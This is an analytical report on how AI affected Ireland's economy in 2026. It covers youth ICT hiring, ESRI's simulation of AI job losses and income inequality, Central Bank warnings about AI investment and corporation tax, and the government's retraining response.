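The timing gives some support to the AI explanation. A correction should end once firms have shed their surplus staff, but young people's employment in ICT was still well below its 2023 level three years later. Meanwhile, AI systems had become much better at programming. But a long slump in graduate hiring is only indirect evidence, because firms may have had other reasons to stay cautious, including US tariffs.

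A fall in junior openings does more harm when many graduates have trained for those jobs. Hrynczuk noted that in 2023 Ireland had 39.5 graduates in science, technology, engineering and maths for every 1,000 people in their twenties, compared with 22.4 in the EU as a whole.

ICT degrees were the first choice of 4,067 applicants to Irish colleges in 2023 and 3,265 in 2026, a drop of a fifth, even though total applications rose by 14 per cent. The applicants may have been reacting to news about AI or to layoffs at technology companies, but the figures don't show which. If the trend lasts, fewer computing graduates will be looking for work around 2030. A fall in the number of young ICT workers could then reflect young people's choices as much as employers'.

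### Later evidence from Irish employers

A survey by the recruitment site IrishJobs in May appeared to confirm the Department's worries. RTÉ's *Almost half of employers reduce entry and graduate level roles* reported that the cuts came amid rising labour costs and growing use of AI. The poll covered more than 500 employers, according to TechCentral.ie's *Demand for entry level and graduate employees wanes* (2026). It also suggested that employers had come to prefer existing skills over the potential to learn, which works against young people whatever the reason for the preference.

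The headline finding is weaker evidence about AI than it looks. Jobs.ie's *Ireland's Job Market 2026* (2026) lists what seems to be the same result, 47 per cent of employers reducing entry-level roles, under the effects of a higher minimum wage. A higher minimum wage makes inexperienced staff more expensive, and it would affect cafés much more than software companies. Nearly half of the employers in the IrishJobs survey also planned to hire more people in the second half of the year.

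PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) divided Irish occupations into four groups by exposure to AI. Job postings in the most exposed group rose 17 per cent, from about 301,000 in 2024 to 352,000 in 2025, and postings in the other three groups also grew. These figures count adverts, not people hired, and combine posts for beginners with posts for managers. They make it harder to argue that AI was reducing demand for exposed occupations as a whole, but openings for juniors could still have fallen.

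Ibec's *The impact of AI on the labour market is still not clear* (2026) showed that the main employers' group was still undecided in the summer. By October, there was a more worrying figure in the Irish Times' *Entry-level hiring in AI-augmented sectors drops by 16%* (2026), which covered the latest Labour Market Pulse, a survey associated with IDA Ireland, the state agency that attracts foreign companies.

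The 2024 study implies that "augmented" workers, those whom AI helps, should be fairly safe. A large fall in entry-level hiring among them would mean that this protection does not extend to beginners. That could happen if an experienced analyst with an AI assistant no longer needs a junior to prepare the figures. The junior and the analyst may have the same occupation code and therefore the same complementarity score. But the 16 per cent figure measures a change in hiring rather than AI's effect on it, so the rival explanations for the Department's figures apply here too.

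### Young and older workers elsewhere

Foreign studies, mostly from the United States, give the Department's interpretation some support. An early version of a Stanford study, from August 2025, found a 13 per cent relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, as Gizmodo noted, and the Department cited a later figure of 16 per cent. The August 2026 version, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, put the gap at 19 per cent. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. The ECB's Til Pommer reported in June that AI had widened the gap in US job growth between occupations at high and low risk of substitution, without a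 matching gap in wages. The French Treasury was more sceptical, concluding that studies could not yet determine AI's total effect on employment, partly because firms still made only modest use of it. It added that the first redundancies attributable to AI were mainly in finance and IT.

The American and French results resemble the Irish one in that the change appears among new recruits and hardly at all in total employment. They are also more precise, since they compare occupations rather than whole sectors. The resemblance makes it more likely that AI was at least part of the cause in Ireland, but does not prove it, because the technology industry's correction was also international.

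By contrast, the audience at a conference on the future of work at the start of December heard that mature and young workers had been hit about equally, according to The Irish Times' *Public and private sector action required to deal with AI impact* (2026). Barbara Gerstenberger of Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions, said hiring patterns had changed in the sectors that had incorporated AI most effectively.

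Her remark is compatible with the Department's finding, but an equal effect on both age groups does not easily fit the ICT figures, in which the number of young workers fell by more than a third while the number of older ones rose. An average across many sectors or countries may conceal what happened in Irish technology. Or older people who lose their jobs may struggle to get hired again, which the Department's totals would miss because so many younger colleagues were turning 30 and joining the older group.

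Irish researchers could test these explanations with data that the state already collects. Payroll tax returns show whom each firm hires every month, and official surveys record whether firms use AI. By linking the two, researchers could compare firms in the same industry that adopted AI with those that did not, before and after adoption. If both groups of software companies had cut graduate hiring equally, the correction after the pandemic would be the better explanation. The evidence that AI reduced hiring would be considerably stronger if the adopters had followed the same trend as the others before adoption and then cut graduate hiring much more.

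## April to July 2026: estimates of job losses and income inequality

On 9 April 2026, ESRI and the Department published a study of how household incomes would change if many people lost their jobs to AI. Doorley and colleagues simulated a loss of 7 per cent of jobs and estimated the effect on wages, investment income, taxes and welfare payments. In their simulation, average household income fell and inequality rose moderately. The effect on the public finances ranged from a substantial gain to a very large loss.

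The researchers took the 7 per cent figure from an American study and used it as an input to their model, so the simulation cannot confirm or refute it. Much of the press coverage nevertheless treated it as the main finding. The Journal's *One in 14 Irish jobs could be taken by AI soon*, for example, attributed the estimate to ESRI.

### Where the 7 per cent comes from

Briggs and Kodnani made the estimate for the United States in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT came out. They assumed that AI would replace every job in which it could automate at least half of the tasks. This rule is crude because an employer might keep a clerk whose job is 60 per cent automatable and give her other work, or dismiss two of five clerks whose jobs are only 40 per cent automatable.

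By the 2024 study's method, about 30 per cent of workers in both Ireland and the United States are in occupations at risk of substitution, which partly justifies using an American total for Ireland.

In their slides for the study's launch, *AI & income inequality in Ireland*, Doorley, O'Connor and colleagues (2026) labelled the 7 per cent scenario an "upper bound". Other estimates were much lower. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for instance, put the loss of employment at 0.9 to 1.1 per cent. But 7 per cent is not the maximum possible loss from AI, and the researchers' own alternative scenarios went up to 10 per cent.

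Seven per cent of average employment in 2025 is about 197,000 jobs. If everyone who lost a job kept looking for work and nobody found any, unemployment would rise from 4.7 to about 11 per cent of the labour force, still below its level in 2013.

### Which jobs disappear

To divide the losses among occupations, the researchers started with the 2024 study's C-AIOE scores, which combine exposure with complementarity. They averaged the scores within 39 groups of occupations, such as sales workers or teachers, and gave more weight to occupations that employ more people. They then rescaled the averages so that the lowest group, health professionals, scored 0. The percentage of jobs that each group loses is, in effect:

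$$\text{loss}_g = 7\% \times \frac{s_g}{\bar{s}}$$

Here s is the group's rescaled score and s̄ is the average across all workers, which is about 1.49. General and keyboard clerks score 3.83, or 2.6 times the average, so they lose 18 per cent of their jobs, more than any other group. ICT professionals lose 13.7 per cent and building workers 0.6 per cent.

Health professionals lose no jobs, but only because the rescaling set their score to 0. The original scores were much closer, at 3.73 for health professionals and 5.67 for clerks. If the researchers had divided the losses in proportion to those scores, health professionals would have lost about 6 per cent of their jobs and clerks about 9 per cent. Exposure scores only rank occupations, so neither version is the correct one, and the order of the groups is more reliable than the size of the gaps between them.

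Some individual results are also odd. Cleaners and helpers lose a larger share of their jobs (6.9 per cent) than teachers (5.3 per cent), even though the scores do not cover robots. This is probably because teaching gets a large discount for complementarity and cleaning does not.

Doorley and colleagues published loss rates and employment for each group. Multiplying the two gives the following totals for broader categories:

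| Occupations | Jobs lost | Share of all jobs | Share of all losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical workers | 15.0% | 8% | 18% |
| Technicians and associate professionals | 8.6% | 13% | 16% |
| Professionals | 7.6% | 28% | 30% |
| Service and sales workers | 6.5% | 16% | 15% |
| Machine operators and drivers | 5.6% | 6% | 5% |
| Managers | 4.4% | 9% | 6% |
| Elementary occupations | 4.4% | 7% | 5% |
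| Farm workers | 3.2% | 3% | 2% |
| Craft and building workers | 3.0% | 9% | 4% |

Managers, professionals and technicians together hold half of all jobs in the simulation and suffer 52 per cent of the losses, hardly more than their share. Clerks have by far the highest loss rate, and the median salary in the four clerical groups is between about €27,000 and €37,000. Chief executives and senior officials, the best-paid group, lose only 2.5 per cent of their jobs. These results fit poorly with some of the headlines. The Irish Times' *AI revolution to have severe effect on Irish economy* (2026) reported that the most educated workers in the best-paid jobs would be hit hardest.

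In its news release, *Challenges and opportunities posed by artificial intelligence for income inequality*, the ESRI also described the losses as concentrated among highly educated workers. The study reports results by occupation and income but not by education, so this claim relies on the link between education and exposure to AI. It could still be true, because many graduates work in office jobs below professional level. In the 2024 study, people with an honours bachelor's degree were more likely than the average worker to be in an at-risk occupation. Even so, a clerk without a degree is at greater risk of job loss in this simulation than a typical professional.

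### Higher wages and investment income

The researchers assume that people who keep their jobs get a pay rise because AI makes them more productive. The average rise is 2.6 per cent, a figure also taken from Briggs and Kodnani. Occupations with higher complementarity get larger rises, so one that scores 10 per cent above the average gets about 2.9 per cent. Workers' gains are similar at all levels of household income, ranging from 2.2 to 2.8 per cent.

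The size of the rise is uncertain. Doorley and colleagues described 2.6 per cent both as growth in productivity and as the median estimate of wage changes in several studies. Wages would grow as much as productivity only if employers passed on the whole gain to their staff. With nearly 200,000 more people looking for work, employers might not need to pass on all of it.

The third change is a rise of 0.4 percentage points in the return on savings and investments, a figure from IMF researchers. The official survey of household incomes records income from interest, dividends and similar sources, but not how much capital people own. The researchers therefore estimated capital by assuming a return of 1.005 per cent, the average rate on longer-term bank deposits in 2022. A household with €1,005 of investment income would be estimated to have €100,000 of capital. At the new return of 1.405 per cent,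 it would receive €1,405, an increase of 40 per cent.

This method probably overstates the gain for people who own shares. If the household's investments actually paid 4 per cent, €1,005 of income would imply only about €25,000 of capital, and the higher return would bring in an extra €100 instead of €400. The estimate could also be too low, because investors in technology companies might earn much more than an extra 0.4 percentage points and the survey does not adequately cover the richest 1 per cent.

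### Taxes and welfare

SWITCH is ESRI's computer model of the Irish tax and welfare system. It applies the 2025 rules to a representative sample of households from the 2022 income survey, with incomes adjusted for growth since then. The researchers ran the model before and after the changes to jobs, wages and investment income to compare each household's disposable income, which is its income after taxes are deducted and welfare payments added.

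The computer randomly picked which workers within each group of occupations lost their jobs. A single draw could, by chance, pick unusually rich or poor people, so the researchers averaged the results of 50 draws.

In SWITCH, these workers have been unemployed for more than nine months. By then they have used up the benefits earned through their social insurance contributions, and any further help usually depends on their household's other income. The results therefore reflect a fairly bad point for these workers, about a year after they lost their jobs. They also leave out Pay-Related Benefit, a new payment linked to previous earnings, which could reduce the loss of income for people who are out of work only briefly.

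Random selection also means that, in the simulation, a 25-year-old programmer is no more likely to lose a job than a 50-year-old one. The Department's evidence from February suggested that firms were mostly keeping their staff and hiring fewer young people. If that pattern continues, many of those who lose out will be graduates living with their parents, and the effect on household incomes could be quite different from the simulated one.

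### Which households lose most

In the two poorest tenths of the population, 0.7 and 0.8 per cent of people become unemployed, compared with 5.1 and 5.3 per cent in the two richest tenths. Part of this gap is unrelated to AI, because poorer households contain fewer workers, and some, such as pensioners living alone, contain none. Heavy losses in rich households also do not necessarily mean heavy losses in well-paid jobs, since a clerk on €30,000 who is married to an engineer belongs to a high-income household.

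To see how much AI exposure mattered, the researchers reran the simulation with the same total losses and gains spread evenly across occupations. High-income households lost less than in the main scenario, so exposure explains part of their losses in that scenario.

Before taxes and welfare, the average loss ranges from 1 per cent of income in the poorest tenth of households to 6 per cent in the second-richest tenth. The richest tenth loses slightly less than 6 per cent because it owns most of the capital. Higher welfare payments and lower taxes offset almost all of the loss for the poorest fifth and about half of it at the top, so the second-richest tenth ends up with about 3 per cent less to spend.

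These figures are averages. In every group, most households keep their jobs and become slightly better off, while a small number lose a salary.

Doorley and colleagues repeated the analysis with an exposure index that researchers at the European Commission built from 59 work tasks, 14 cognitive abilities and 328 AI benchmarks. The pattern of income losses was very similar. This is good evidence that the distribution of the losses doesn't depend on the choice of index, but it doesn't test their size, because the total was still set at 7 per cent.

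### Why inequality rises when the rich lose more

The *Gini coefficient* is a standard measure of income inequality. It is 0 if every household has the same income and close to 100 per cent if one household has everything. For n households with incomes y and an average income of ȳ, the formula is:

$$G = \frac{1}{2n^2\bar{y}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} |y_i - y_j|$$

The double sum adds the income gaps between all pairs of households, so G is half the average gap divided by average income.

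In the study, the Gini coefficient rises even though richer households lose more on average. Suppose, for example, that two households have €40,000 each and two have €80,000 each, which gives a Gini of 17 per cent. One of the richer households then falls to €20,000 after a job loss, while the other gets a pay rise to €82,000. The richer pair has lost 36 per cent of its income and the poorer pair has lost nothing. The Gini still rises to 26 per cent, because one formerly richer household is now the poorest of the four and the other is further ahead than before.

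The researchers tested 50 scenarios, with job losses of up to 10 per cent and pay rises of up to 5 per cent. The Gini coefficient rose in all of them, by between 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points. It rose least when only investment income changed, and most in a scenario with heavy job losses and large pay rises.

Inequality rose in every scenario partly because every scenario included a higher return on capital, which was enough by itself to raise the Gini by 0.3 points. A scenario with few job losses and no change in the return on capital might have shown almost no increase. The finding is more robust for larger job losses, since most of the increase then comes from the gap between people who keep their jobs and people who don't.

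Average income varies much more between scenarios. With a 10 per cent loss of jobs and no pay rise, the richest third of households would lose 6 per cent of their disposable income. With a 5 per cent pay rise and no job losses, they would gain 4 per cent. Average income hardly changes when job losses and pay rises are moderate and similar in percentage terms.

### The cost to the public finances

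When people lose their jobs, the state collects less income tax and social insurance and pays out more in welfare. Doorley and colleagues estimated the change in net revenue, which is income tax and social insurance receipts minus welfare payments. It fell by nearly a quarter in the worst scenario and rose by 14 per cent in the best. The range is too wide for the study to be much use as a budget forecast, but it shows how much net revenue depends on the balance between job losses and pay rises.

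A quarter of this net revenue is much less than a quarter of everything the state collects. The measure leaves out VAT, which would fall if households spent less, and corporation tax, which could rise if AI made companies more profitable.

In 2025, income tax brought in an estimated 34 per cent of all tax revenue, while taxes on wealth and capital brought in only 5 per cent. If AI moves income from workers to the owners of capital, Ireland will tax that income more lightly. The researchers therefore suggested that the state might need to broaden its tax base and tax wealth and capital more.

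### If people find new jobs

The study's main limit is that it holds the mix of occupations fixed and counts no new jobs. This affects each result differently.

The 7 per cent is a gross loss, which leaves out any jobs that AI creates. If a bank replaced 100 clerks with AI and hired 30 people to run and check the system, it would have 70 fewer jobs, but the gross loss would be 100. Employment could therefore fall by less than the scenario implies, even if AI displaced as many people as the researchers assumed.

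The estimated income losses are probably too large for periods much longer than a year, because nobody in the simulation finds work again. High-income households might recover faster than others. IMF research on the United Kingdom and Brazil found that university-educated workers were more likely than others to move into occupations that AI complements.

The effect on inequality would depend on what jobs displaced workers found. If they found new jobs at their old pay, much of the increase in the Gini coefficient would disappear. But if graduates took jobs in shops and cafés, they might displace less educated workers, and some of the losses would shift to people on lower incomes. Doorley argued that a fast digital transition would minimise the effect on inequality. The simulation compares incomes before and after a single change, so it does not test whether a fast transition would be better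 than a slow one.

New jobs would bring in tax and reduce welfare spending, so the worst result is too pessimistic for the long run. It might be too optimistic for the short run, because households that lose income also spend less, which could cost other people their jobs. The model also leaves out this effect. A change in the mix of occupations would affect the gain in investment income least, since the researchers applied that gain regardless of people's jobs.

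### The July figure of 110,000 jobs

The estimate of about 110,000 vulnerable jobs, which made the news on 3 July, came from *Engineering and AI*, a report by the professional body Engineers Ireland. When it announced the report, the organisation named no individual authors and did not explain the calculation. It said the figure depended on existing Irish and foreign estimates of AI's effect on jobs being accurate, so the figure is not a new measurement.

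The figure, about 4 per cent of employment, is roughly midway between the 1 per cent loss implied by Acemoglu's estimate and the 7 per cent in the April scenario. The clerical and technology jobs that Engineers Ireland considered most at risk are also among the hardest hit in the April study. This agreement would add little support if the April study was one of Engineers Ireland's domestic sources.

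Engineers Ireland was cautious about how much AI had changed so far, citing American research in which nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity. It also warned that heavy reliance on AI could leave young engineers with fewer chances to learn by doing, which would harm the profession even if no engineer lost a job.

### Comparing the estimates

The numbers of jobs in this table are shares of average employment in 2025, except for the last, which is Engineers Ireland's own figure.

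| Estimate | What it counts | Number of jobs | Period | Exposure or loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63% (2024) | Jobs in occupations with above-median exposure to AI | 1.8 million | None | Exposure |
| 30% (2024) | The part of the 63% with low complementarity | 845,000 | None | Exposure, with a higher relative risk of replacement |
| At least 14% (March 2026) | Jobs highly exposed to AI and digital automation, with little potential for augmentation | 395,000 | None | Exposure |
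| 7% (April 2026) | Jobs that AI displaces in the central scenario | 197,000 | Short to medium term, without dates | Assumed loss |
| 110,000 (July 2026) | Jobs that may be vulnerable to automation by AI | 110,000 | Short to medium term, without dates | Possible loss, based on other estimates |

The figures count different things, and none of them is a forecast with a date and a probability attached.

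Doorley and colleagues simulated job losses in every group of occupations except health professionals, so many of the 7 per cent who lose their jobs in the simulation, including some teachers and cleaners, would probably not be in the Bank's 14 per cent.

Commentators have sometimes combined the figures. TASC's *The State We Are In* (2026) cited the 30 per cent of jobs at comparatively high risk of displacement alongside a warning that lost income would probably outweigh the gains and that inequality would rise moderately. The warning matches the result of the April study, which assumed that 7 per cent of jobs would be lost. If AI displaced close to 30 per cent of workers, the losses would be three times as large as in the most extreme scenario that Doorley and colleagues tested, and there would be no reason to expect only a moderate rise in inequality.

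## June to November 2026: AI investment, share prices and Ireland's public finances

In its June *Quarterly Bulletin*, the Central Bank of Ireland raised its forecast for growth in modified domestic demand in 2026 from 2.9 to 3.3 per cent. War in the Middle East had pushed up energy prices and squeezed household budgets, but strong business investment, particularly in AI and data centres, more than made up for it. By November the Bank also saw AI investment as a threat to financial stability, because companies around the world were borrowing so much to pay for it.

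### Strong growth, few new jobs

The June upgrade came largely from multinationals' purchases of machinery and equipment. Imports of these goods were 45 per cent higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and imports of office machines and data-processing equipment more than doubled. On the Bank's modified measure, AI-related hardware for data centres now made up over half of Irish investment in machinery and equipment.

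This investment adds much less to Irish incomes than the forecast might suggest. If a technology company imports €1 billion of servers, modified domestic demand rises by €1 billion because it does not subtract imports, even though nearly all of the money goes to foreign manufacturers. GDP does subtract imports, so the investment and the import cancel out. Installing the servers creates some work for Irish electricians and builders, but that work is worth far less than €1 billion.

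By contrast, the Bank cut its forecast for employment growth in 2026 from 1.9 to 1.2 per cent. The Labour Force Survey showed no growth in employment over the year to the first quarter, though payroll data were less weak. Output in the sectors that mainly serve the home market grew by 1.4 per cent, while modified domestic demand grew by 4.3 per cent. These figures are not evidence that AI was replacing workers, because higher energy prices were also hurting employers and their customers.

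The investment could also stop quickly. It depends on a small number of foreign companies, and the Bank expected new chips and the replacement of old data-centre equipment to make imports more erratic. A data centre can't leave Ireland, but its servers need replacing every few years, and each time the owner can put the new ones in another country.

### Share prices, debt and circular financing

The Bank was worried about AI shares before the Outlook gave valuation risk a higher rating in February. In November 2025 its director of financial stability, Mark Cassidy, said that the ten largest US companies had produced 45 per cent of the gains in the S&P 500 share index since April, according to The Irish Times' *Central Bank warns of risks to Ireland amid ‘stretched’ US tech valuations* (2025). The Irish Examiner's *'Disorderly correction' to AI-fuelled surge in US stocks could 'spill over'*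 reported the Bank's warning at the time that a "disorderly correction" could reach the Irish economy "through several channels".

The Roscommon Herald's *Global financial risks have intensified this year, Central Bank governor says* attributed the high share valuations in the May 2026 Review partly to strong reported earnings, so the high prices are not necessarily a bubble. Disappointing profit growth could still be enough to bring them down.

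Debt makes such a fall more dangerous. If a company has borrowed, its lenders can lose money as well as its shareholders, and those lenders may have debts of their own. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Financial Stability Review 2026 I* (2026), published on 27 May, listed the combination of high AI valuations and debt-driven investment among the weaknesses that a longer war could expose. RTÉ (2026) reported that AI companies had already raised more debt that year than in any previous full year. Governor Makhlouf was nevertheless more worried about geopolitics, because "we have no control over it".

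The Bank went further in its Review of 19 November. The Dublin Channel's *Central Bank warns global risks to Irish financial system are rising* reports the Bank's findings that global growth increasingly depended on AI investment, much of it funded by debt, and that complex, circular financing had added to the risk.

Circular financing can make demand look stronger than it is. Suppose a chipmaker invests €10 billion in an AI developer, which spends the money on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports €10 billion of sales, but no outside customer has paid for anything. If the developer later fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a large customer. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), also from November, warned in its foreword that circular financing made underlying demand hard to gauge.

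### How a fall could reach Ireland

A fall in AI shares would affect investment funds first. If AI companies made up 30 per cent of a fund and their shares halved, the fund would lose 15 per cent of its value. Foreign investors would bear much of the loss on funds based in Ireland, but the Irish companies that administer the funds would also lose income, because their fees usually depend on the value of the assets. Anthropic floated in November, and the ECB's Review that month included a special feature on the risks from large stock-market flotations and passive investing through index funds.

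The direct effect on Irish households would probably be smaller. They hold much of their wealth in houses and bank deposits, whose value doesn't fall automatically with American shares. Pension savings would lose value, but a 35-year-old has decades to recover and little reason to stop spending now. Someone about to retire could be in a much worse position.

Technology companies' decisions about staff matter more for Ireland. A company whose share price has collapsed finds it harder to raise money and comes under pressure to cut costs. It may stop hiring in Dublin even if its office there is profitable. Many technology workers receive part of their pay in shares. When those shares fall, they earn less and pay less income tax, even if nobody loses a job.

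Suppose the ICT sector had 180,000 workers and cut a tenth of them. If all 18,000 stayed in Ireland and none found work, the unemployment rate would rise by about 0.6 percentage points. The actual rise might be smaller, because ICT companies recruit more heavily from outside the EU than drug makers do, and some of these workers would leave the country. Those who left would not be counted as unemployed, but the state would still lose their income tax and local businesses would lose their custom.

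If AI shares collapsed, American companies would buy less equipment and wealthy Americans would probably spend less, which would reduce demand for Irish exports of goods and services. In the June Bulletin, the Bank attributed over half of US growth in the first quarter to investment in information-processing equipment, and much of the strength of consumer spending to the stock market. Some of the AI hardware that Ireland imports also goes into products for export, so Irish manufacturers could lose orders directly.

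The Bank expected services, led by computer services, to provide most of Ireland's export growth up to 2028. A slump in technology could reduce that growth, though much of the sector's business has little to do with AI. For example, a company in Cork that pays for accounting software will probably keep paying for it after a crash in AI shares.

### Corporation tax from two industries

Companies pay corporation tax on their profits, so a fall in share prices does not by itself reduce the tax. If a company makes €10 billion of taxable profit in Ireland and pays 15 per cent, the state gets €1.5 billion whether the shares trade at €100 or €50. The revenue falls only if the company earns less or books its profits in another country. That fall could take a year or more after a crash, and might not happen at all at a company with a strong existing business.

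A fall in profits would cause the state a serious problem. According to the June Bulletin, corporation tax provided nearly a quarter of government revenue, and ICT and pharmaceutical companies paid over half of that tax. Those two industries therefore supplied roughly an eighth of government revenue through this tax. Drug makers' profits do not depend on AI shares, so they would provide some protection. But technology companies are among the service multinationals that the Bank called "footloose" in March.

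The Central Bank of Ireland estimated that €16.5 billion of 2025's corporation tax was "excess". Without it, the government would have run a deficit of 2.2 per cent of modified gross national income, or GNI*. GNI* is the income of Ireland's residents, including companies, minus some items that reflect multinationals' accounts more than Irish living standards, such as the depreciation of patents and other intellectual property that foreign companies hold in Ireland.

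GDP would be a poor measure for judging the size of the deficit. It fell by 17.1 per cent over the year to the first quarter of 2026, mainly because exports of ingredients for weight-loss drugs dropped from an exceptional peak and trade in goods that multinationals make abroad shrank. The same deficit would have looked much larger as a share of GDP, although most people in Ireland would not have noticed a fall of that size in the economy.

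In his introduction to the June Bulletin, Robert Kelly warned that a sudden decline in excess corporation tax could create a €13.5 billion shortfall by 2028. That figure is a possible gap in a later year's budget, so it is not directly comparable with the €16.5 billion excess, which is revenue already received. Kelly's warning applies to a decline from any cause. The Bank separately named changes to US tax or industrial policy as a risk to Irish revenue, and either could cause such a decline without any trouble in AI.

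Public spending had grown by nearly 10 per cent a year over five years, and the state cannot easily cut nurses' salaries or pensions if a tax windfall from a few companies ends. The Bank therefore wanted a broader tax base and a rule to keep spending growth in line with the economy's long-term growth.

If AI companies' profits fell during a wider crisis, Irish tax revenue would drop just as households and businesses needed help. In November the Bank warned that higher yields on government bonds had already left governments less able to respond to shocks. Ireland could borrow, but it might get worse terms than in calmer times.

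### If AI disappoints, or if it replaces workers

Much of the Bank's analysis concerns what would happen if AI disappointed investors, while the March article and the ESRI study concern the risk that AI works well enough to replace people. Either outcome could raise Irish unemployment, but they would affect different workers and have different effects on tax revenue.

| | AI disappoints | AI replaces workers |
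|---|---|---|
| AI companies' share prices | Fall | Could rise |
| Workers most affected at first | Technology staff and data-centre builders | Clerks and other exposed workers across the economy |
| Corporation tax | Falls if technology profits fall | Could rise if companies book higher profits in Ireland |
| Income tax | Falls with jobs and share-based pay | Falls unless higher wages for other workers make up the loss |
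| Most useful protection | Savings from windfall taxes | Retraining and income support |

ESRI's estimates of the fiscal cost of displacement left out corporation tax. Higher receipts from that tax could offset some of the loss if AI succeeded, but a fall in receipts would add to it if AI disappointed. Adding ESRI's worst result to Kelly's €13.5 billion would therefore combine losses that need not happen together.

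They could happen together, though. If several companies sell AI systems that can do a clerk's work, and competition forces prices down, employers could replace clerks while the companies that built the systems make too little profit to justify their share prices or repay their debts. Ireland would then lose income tax from the clerks and corporation tax from the technology companies.

The Bank touched on both dangers in its comments on private credit, meaning loans made by investment funds and other non-bank lenders. When it presented the May Review, it pointed to US lenders' exposure to AI and to sectors that AI could disrupt (Central Bank of Ireland, 2026). A fund could lose money on a data centre loan if AI earns less than expected, or on a loan to a software company if AI succeeds and customers no longer need the software. A fund with both kinds of loan has some protection, but it could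 still lose on both if AI undercuts established software companies without earning much itself.

### From lost jobs to unpaid mortgages

In November, Makhlouf linked jobs to financial stability, which the Bank had not done in its February Outlook. He described Irish households and businesses as financially healthy, but warned that "any potential disruptive labour market implications from AI" could challenge this resilience, as could rising energy and debt costs.

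That acknowledges the risk but does not estimate it. The Bank's announcement of the Review described no scenario in which AI job losses led to mortgage arrears or bank losses, and the alternative scenarios in the June Bulletin were about energy prices. If the Bank had modelled how AI job losses would affect lenders, it left the result out of the announcement. It kept its capital buffers and mortgage rules unchanged.

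At its November 2025 briefing for analysts, the Central Bank of Ireland (2025) reported that scenario analysis and stress tests had confirmed that households, companies and retail banks were resilient. Such tests usually assume that unemployment rises, whatever the cause, so the results offer some reassurance about AI too.

But banks could face more defaults from permanent displacement than from a recession that initially costs the same number of jobs. A waiter who loses a job in a recession can often return to similar work when customers come back, while a clerk whose occupation has shrunk may be out of work for longer or accept a job that doesn't pay enough to cover the mortgage.

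A simple model shows why the number of lost jobs alone doesn't determine the banks' losses:

$$\text{loss rate} = j \times d \times s$$

Here j is the share of borrowers who lose their jobs, d is the share of those borrowers who default, and s is the share of a defaulted loan that the bank fails to recover. For simplicity, all the loans are the same size.

Suppose a bank has lent €20 billion in mortgages and 7 per cent of its borrowers lose their jobs. If a quarter of those borrowers default and the bank loses 10 per cent of each defaulted loan, its loss is €35 million, or 0.175 per cent of its lending. Now suppose the same number of borrowers lose their jobs, but unemployment lasts longer, so half of them default, and house prices fall far enough for the bank to lose 40 per cent of each defaulted loan. Its loss rises to €280 million, eight times as much.

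These numbers are invented, but they show what a useful test would have to include. Many mortgages depend on two salaries, and the Bank's lending rules limit how much people can borrow relative to their income and the price of their home, which should keep defaults and losses down. But in the ESRI's simulation, people in richer households were the most likely to become unemployed, and these households often have large mortgages. A test that spread job losses evenly across the population could miss many of the borrowers who matter most to the banks.

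## The policy response in 2026: retraining, the budget and the social partners

Retraining and income support are the main protections for workers whom AI replaces, and the government controls both. It launched a good deal of new training in 2026 but opened nearly all of it to everyone, whereas Yadav and McIndoe-Calder had recommended support for the most exposed occupations and sectors. Employers wanted the state to spend more on reskilling, and unions wanted more say over how employers use AI.

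### What people who lose a job can get

An employer who makes someone redundant after at least two years' service must pay a lump sum of two weeks' pay for each year worked, plus one more week. Weekly pay above €600 does not count towards the lump sum.

Since 31 March 2025, people who lose their jobs have also been able to claim Jobseeker's Pay-Related Benefit. Those with at least five years of social insurance contributions get it for about nine months, in three steps. Those with two to five years get half their previous pay, up to €300 a week, for about six months. At the rates that applied when the scheme began, a clerk who had earned €32,000 a year and an accountant who had earned €80,000 would each get the following after five years of contributions:

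| Period | Share of previous pay | Weekly maximum | Clerk, per week | Accountant, per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 13 weeks | 60% | €450 | €369 | €450 |
| Next 13 weeks | 55% | €375 | €338 | €375 |
| Last 13 weeks | 50% | €300 | €300 | €300 |

Over the nine months, the clerk gets about 55 per cent of her former gross pay and the accountant about 24 per cent. During that time, the scheme protects a low-paid clerk fairly well, but not a professional with a large mortgage. After nine months, the stage ESRI simulated in April, most people depend on a means-tested allowance, which a partner's salary can reduce to nothing.

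Nine months is long enough for a short course but not a degree. People who want to study full-time can apply for the Back to Education Allowance, which replaces their jobseeker's payment during the course. They normally must have claimed for three months before a second-level course and nine months before a third-level one, though people who received statutory redundancy can start sooner. The course must usually lead to a higher qualification than they already hold, so a clerk with a history degree might not get the allowance for a second degree in computing, although a one-year higher diploma could qualify.

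### The training money for 2026

Most of the year's training money came from Budget 2026, announced on 7 October 2025, months before the Bank's researchers published their estimate. The National Adult Literacy Agency (NALA, 2025) noted that the day-to-day budget of the department for further and higher education would rise by €241 million, and that much of the department's money would go to apprenticeships, construction and green skills. Those priorities made sense given the housing shortage, but few bookkeepers in their fifties will retrain as electricians.

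The same budget gave €54.2 million to Skillnet Ireland, the state agency that trains people through networks of businesses. Employers were expected to contribute up to €26 million, according to Hotel and Restaurant Times' *Skillnet Ireland to invest €80m in workforce development for businesses in 2026* (2025). This arrangement works best for people whose employers want to keep them, because a firm has very little reason to send its bookkeeper on an AI course if it plans to abolish her job.

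Colleges and adult education centres also received more funding, but perhaps not enough. In *What did Budget 2026 deliver for adult and community education*, AONTAS put the increase for further education and training at €19.2 million and said the sector needed another €59.62 million. AONTAS campaigns for adult education, so its estimate of the need is likely to be high.

### February to April: courses for everyone

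On 3 February, the minister for further and higher education, James Lawless, launched a set of short AI qualifications at Microsoft's Irish offices. SOLAS's *Micro-Qualifications in Artificial Intelligence to address critical skills gaps* (2026) described them as a way to upskill "citizens and Irish businesses". They are part of Skills to Advance, a programme of subsidised training for people in work, so workers could take one before their jobs were at risk.

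The government published its Digital Ireland strategy later that month. In the skills chapter, summarised on gov.ie as *Empower*, it promised to "support workers to navigate the impacts of potential job displacement", including through upskilling and reskilling. This was an official acknowledgement that people might lose their jobs to AI. In *Government publishes new digital AI strategy*, the Taoiseach (prime minister), Micheál Martin, welcomed the strategy mainly as a way to reinforce Ireland's position as a digital leader and attract investment.

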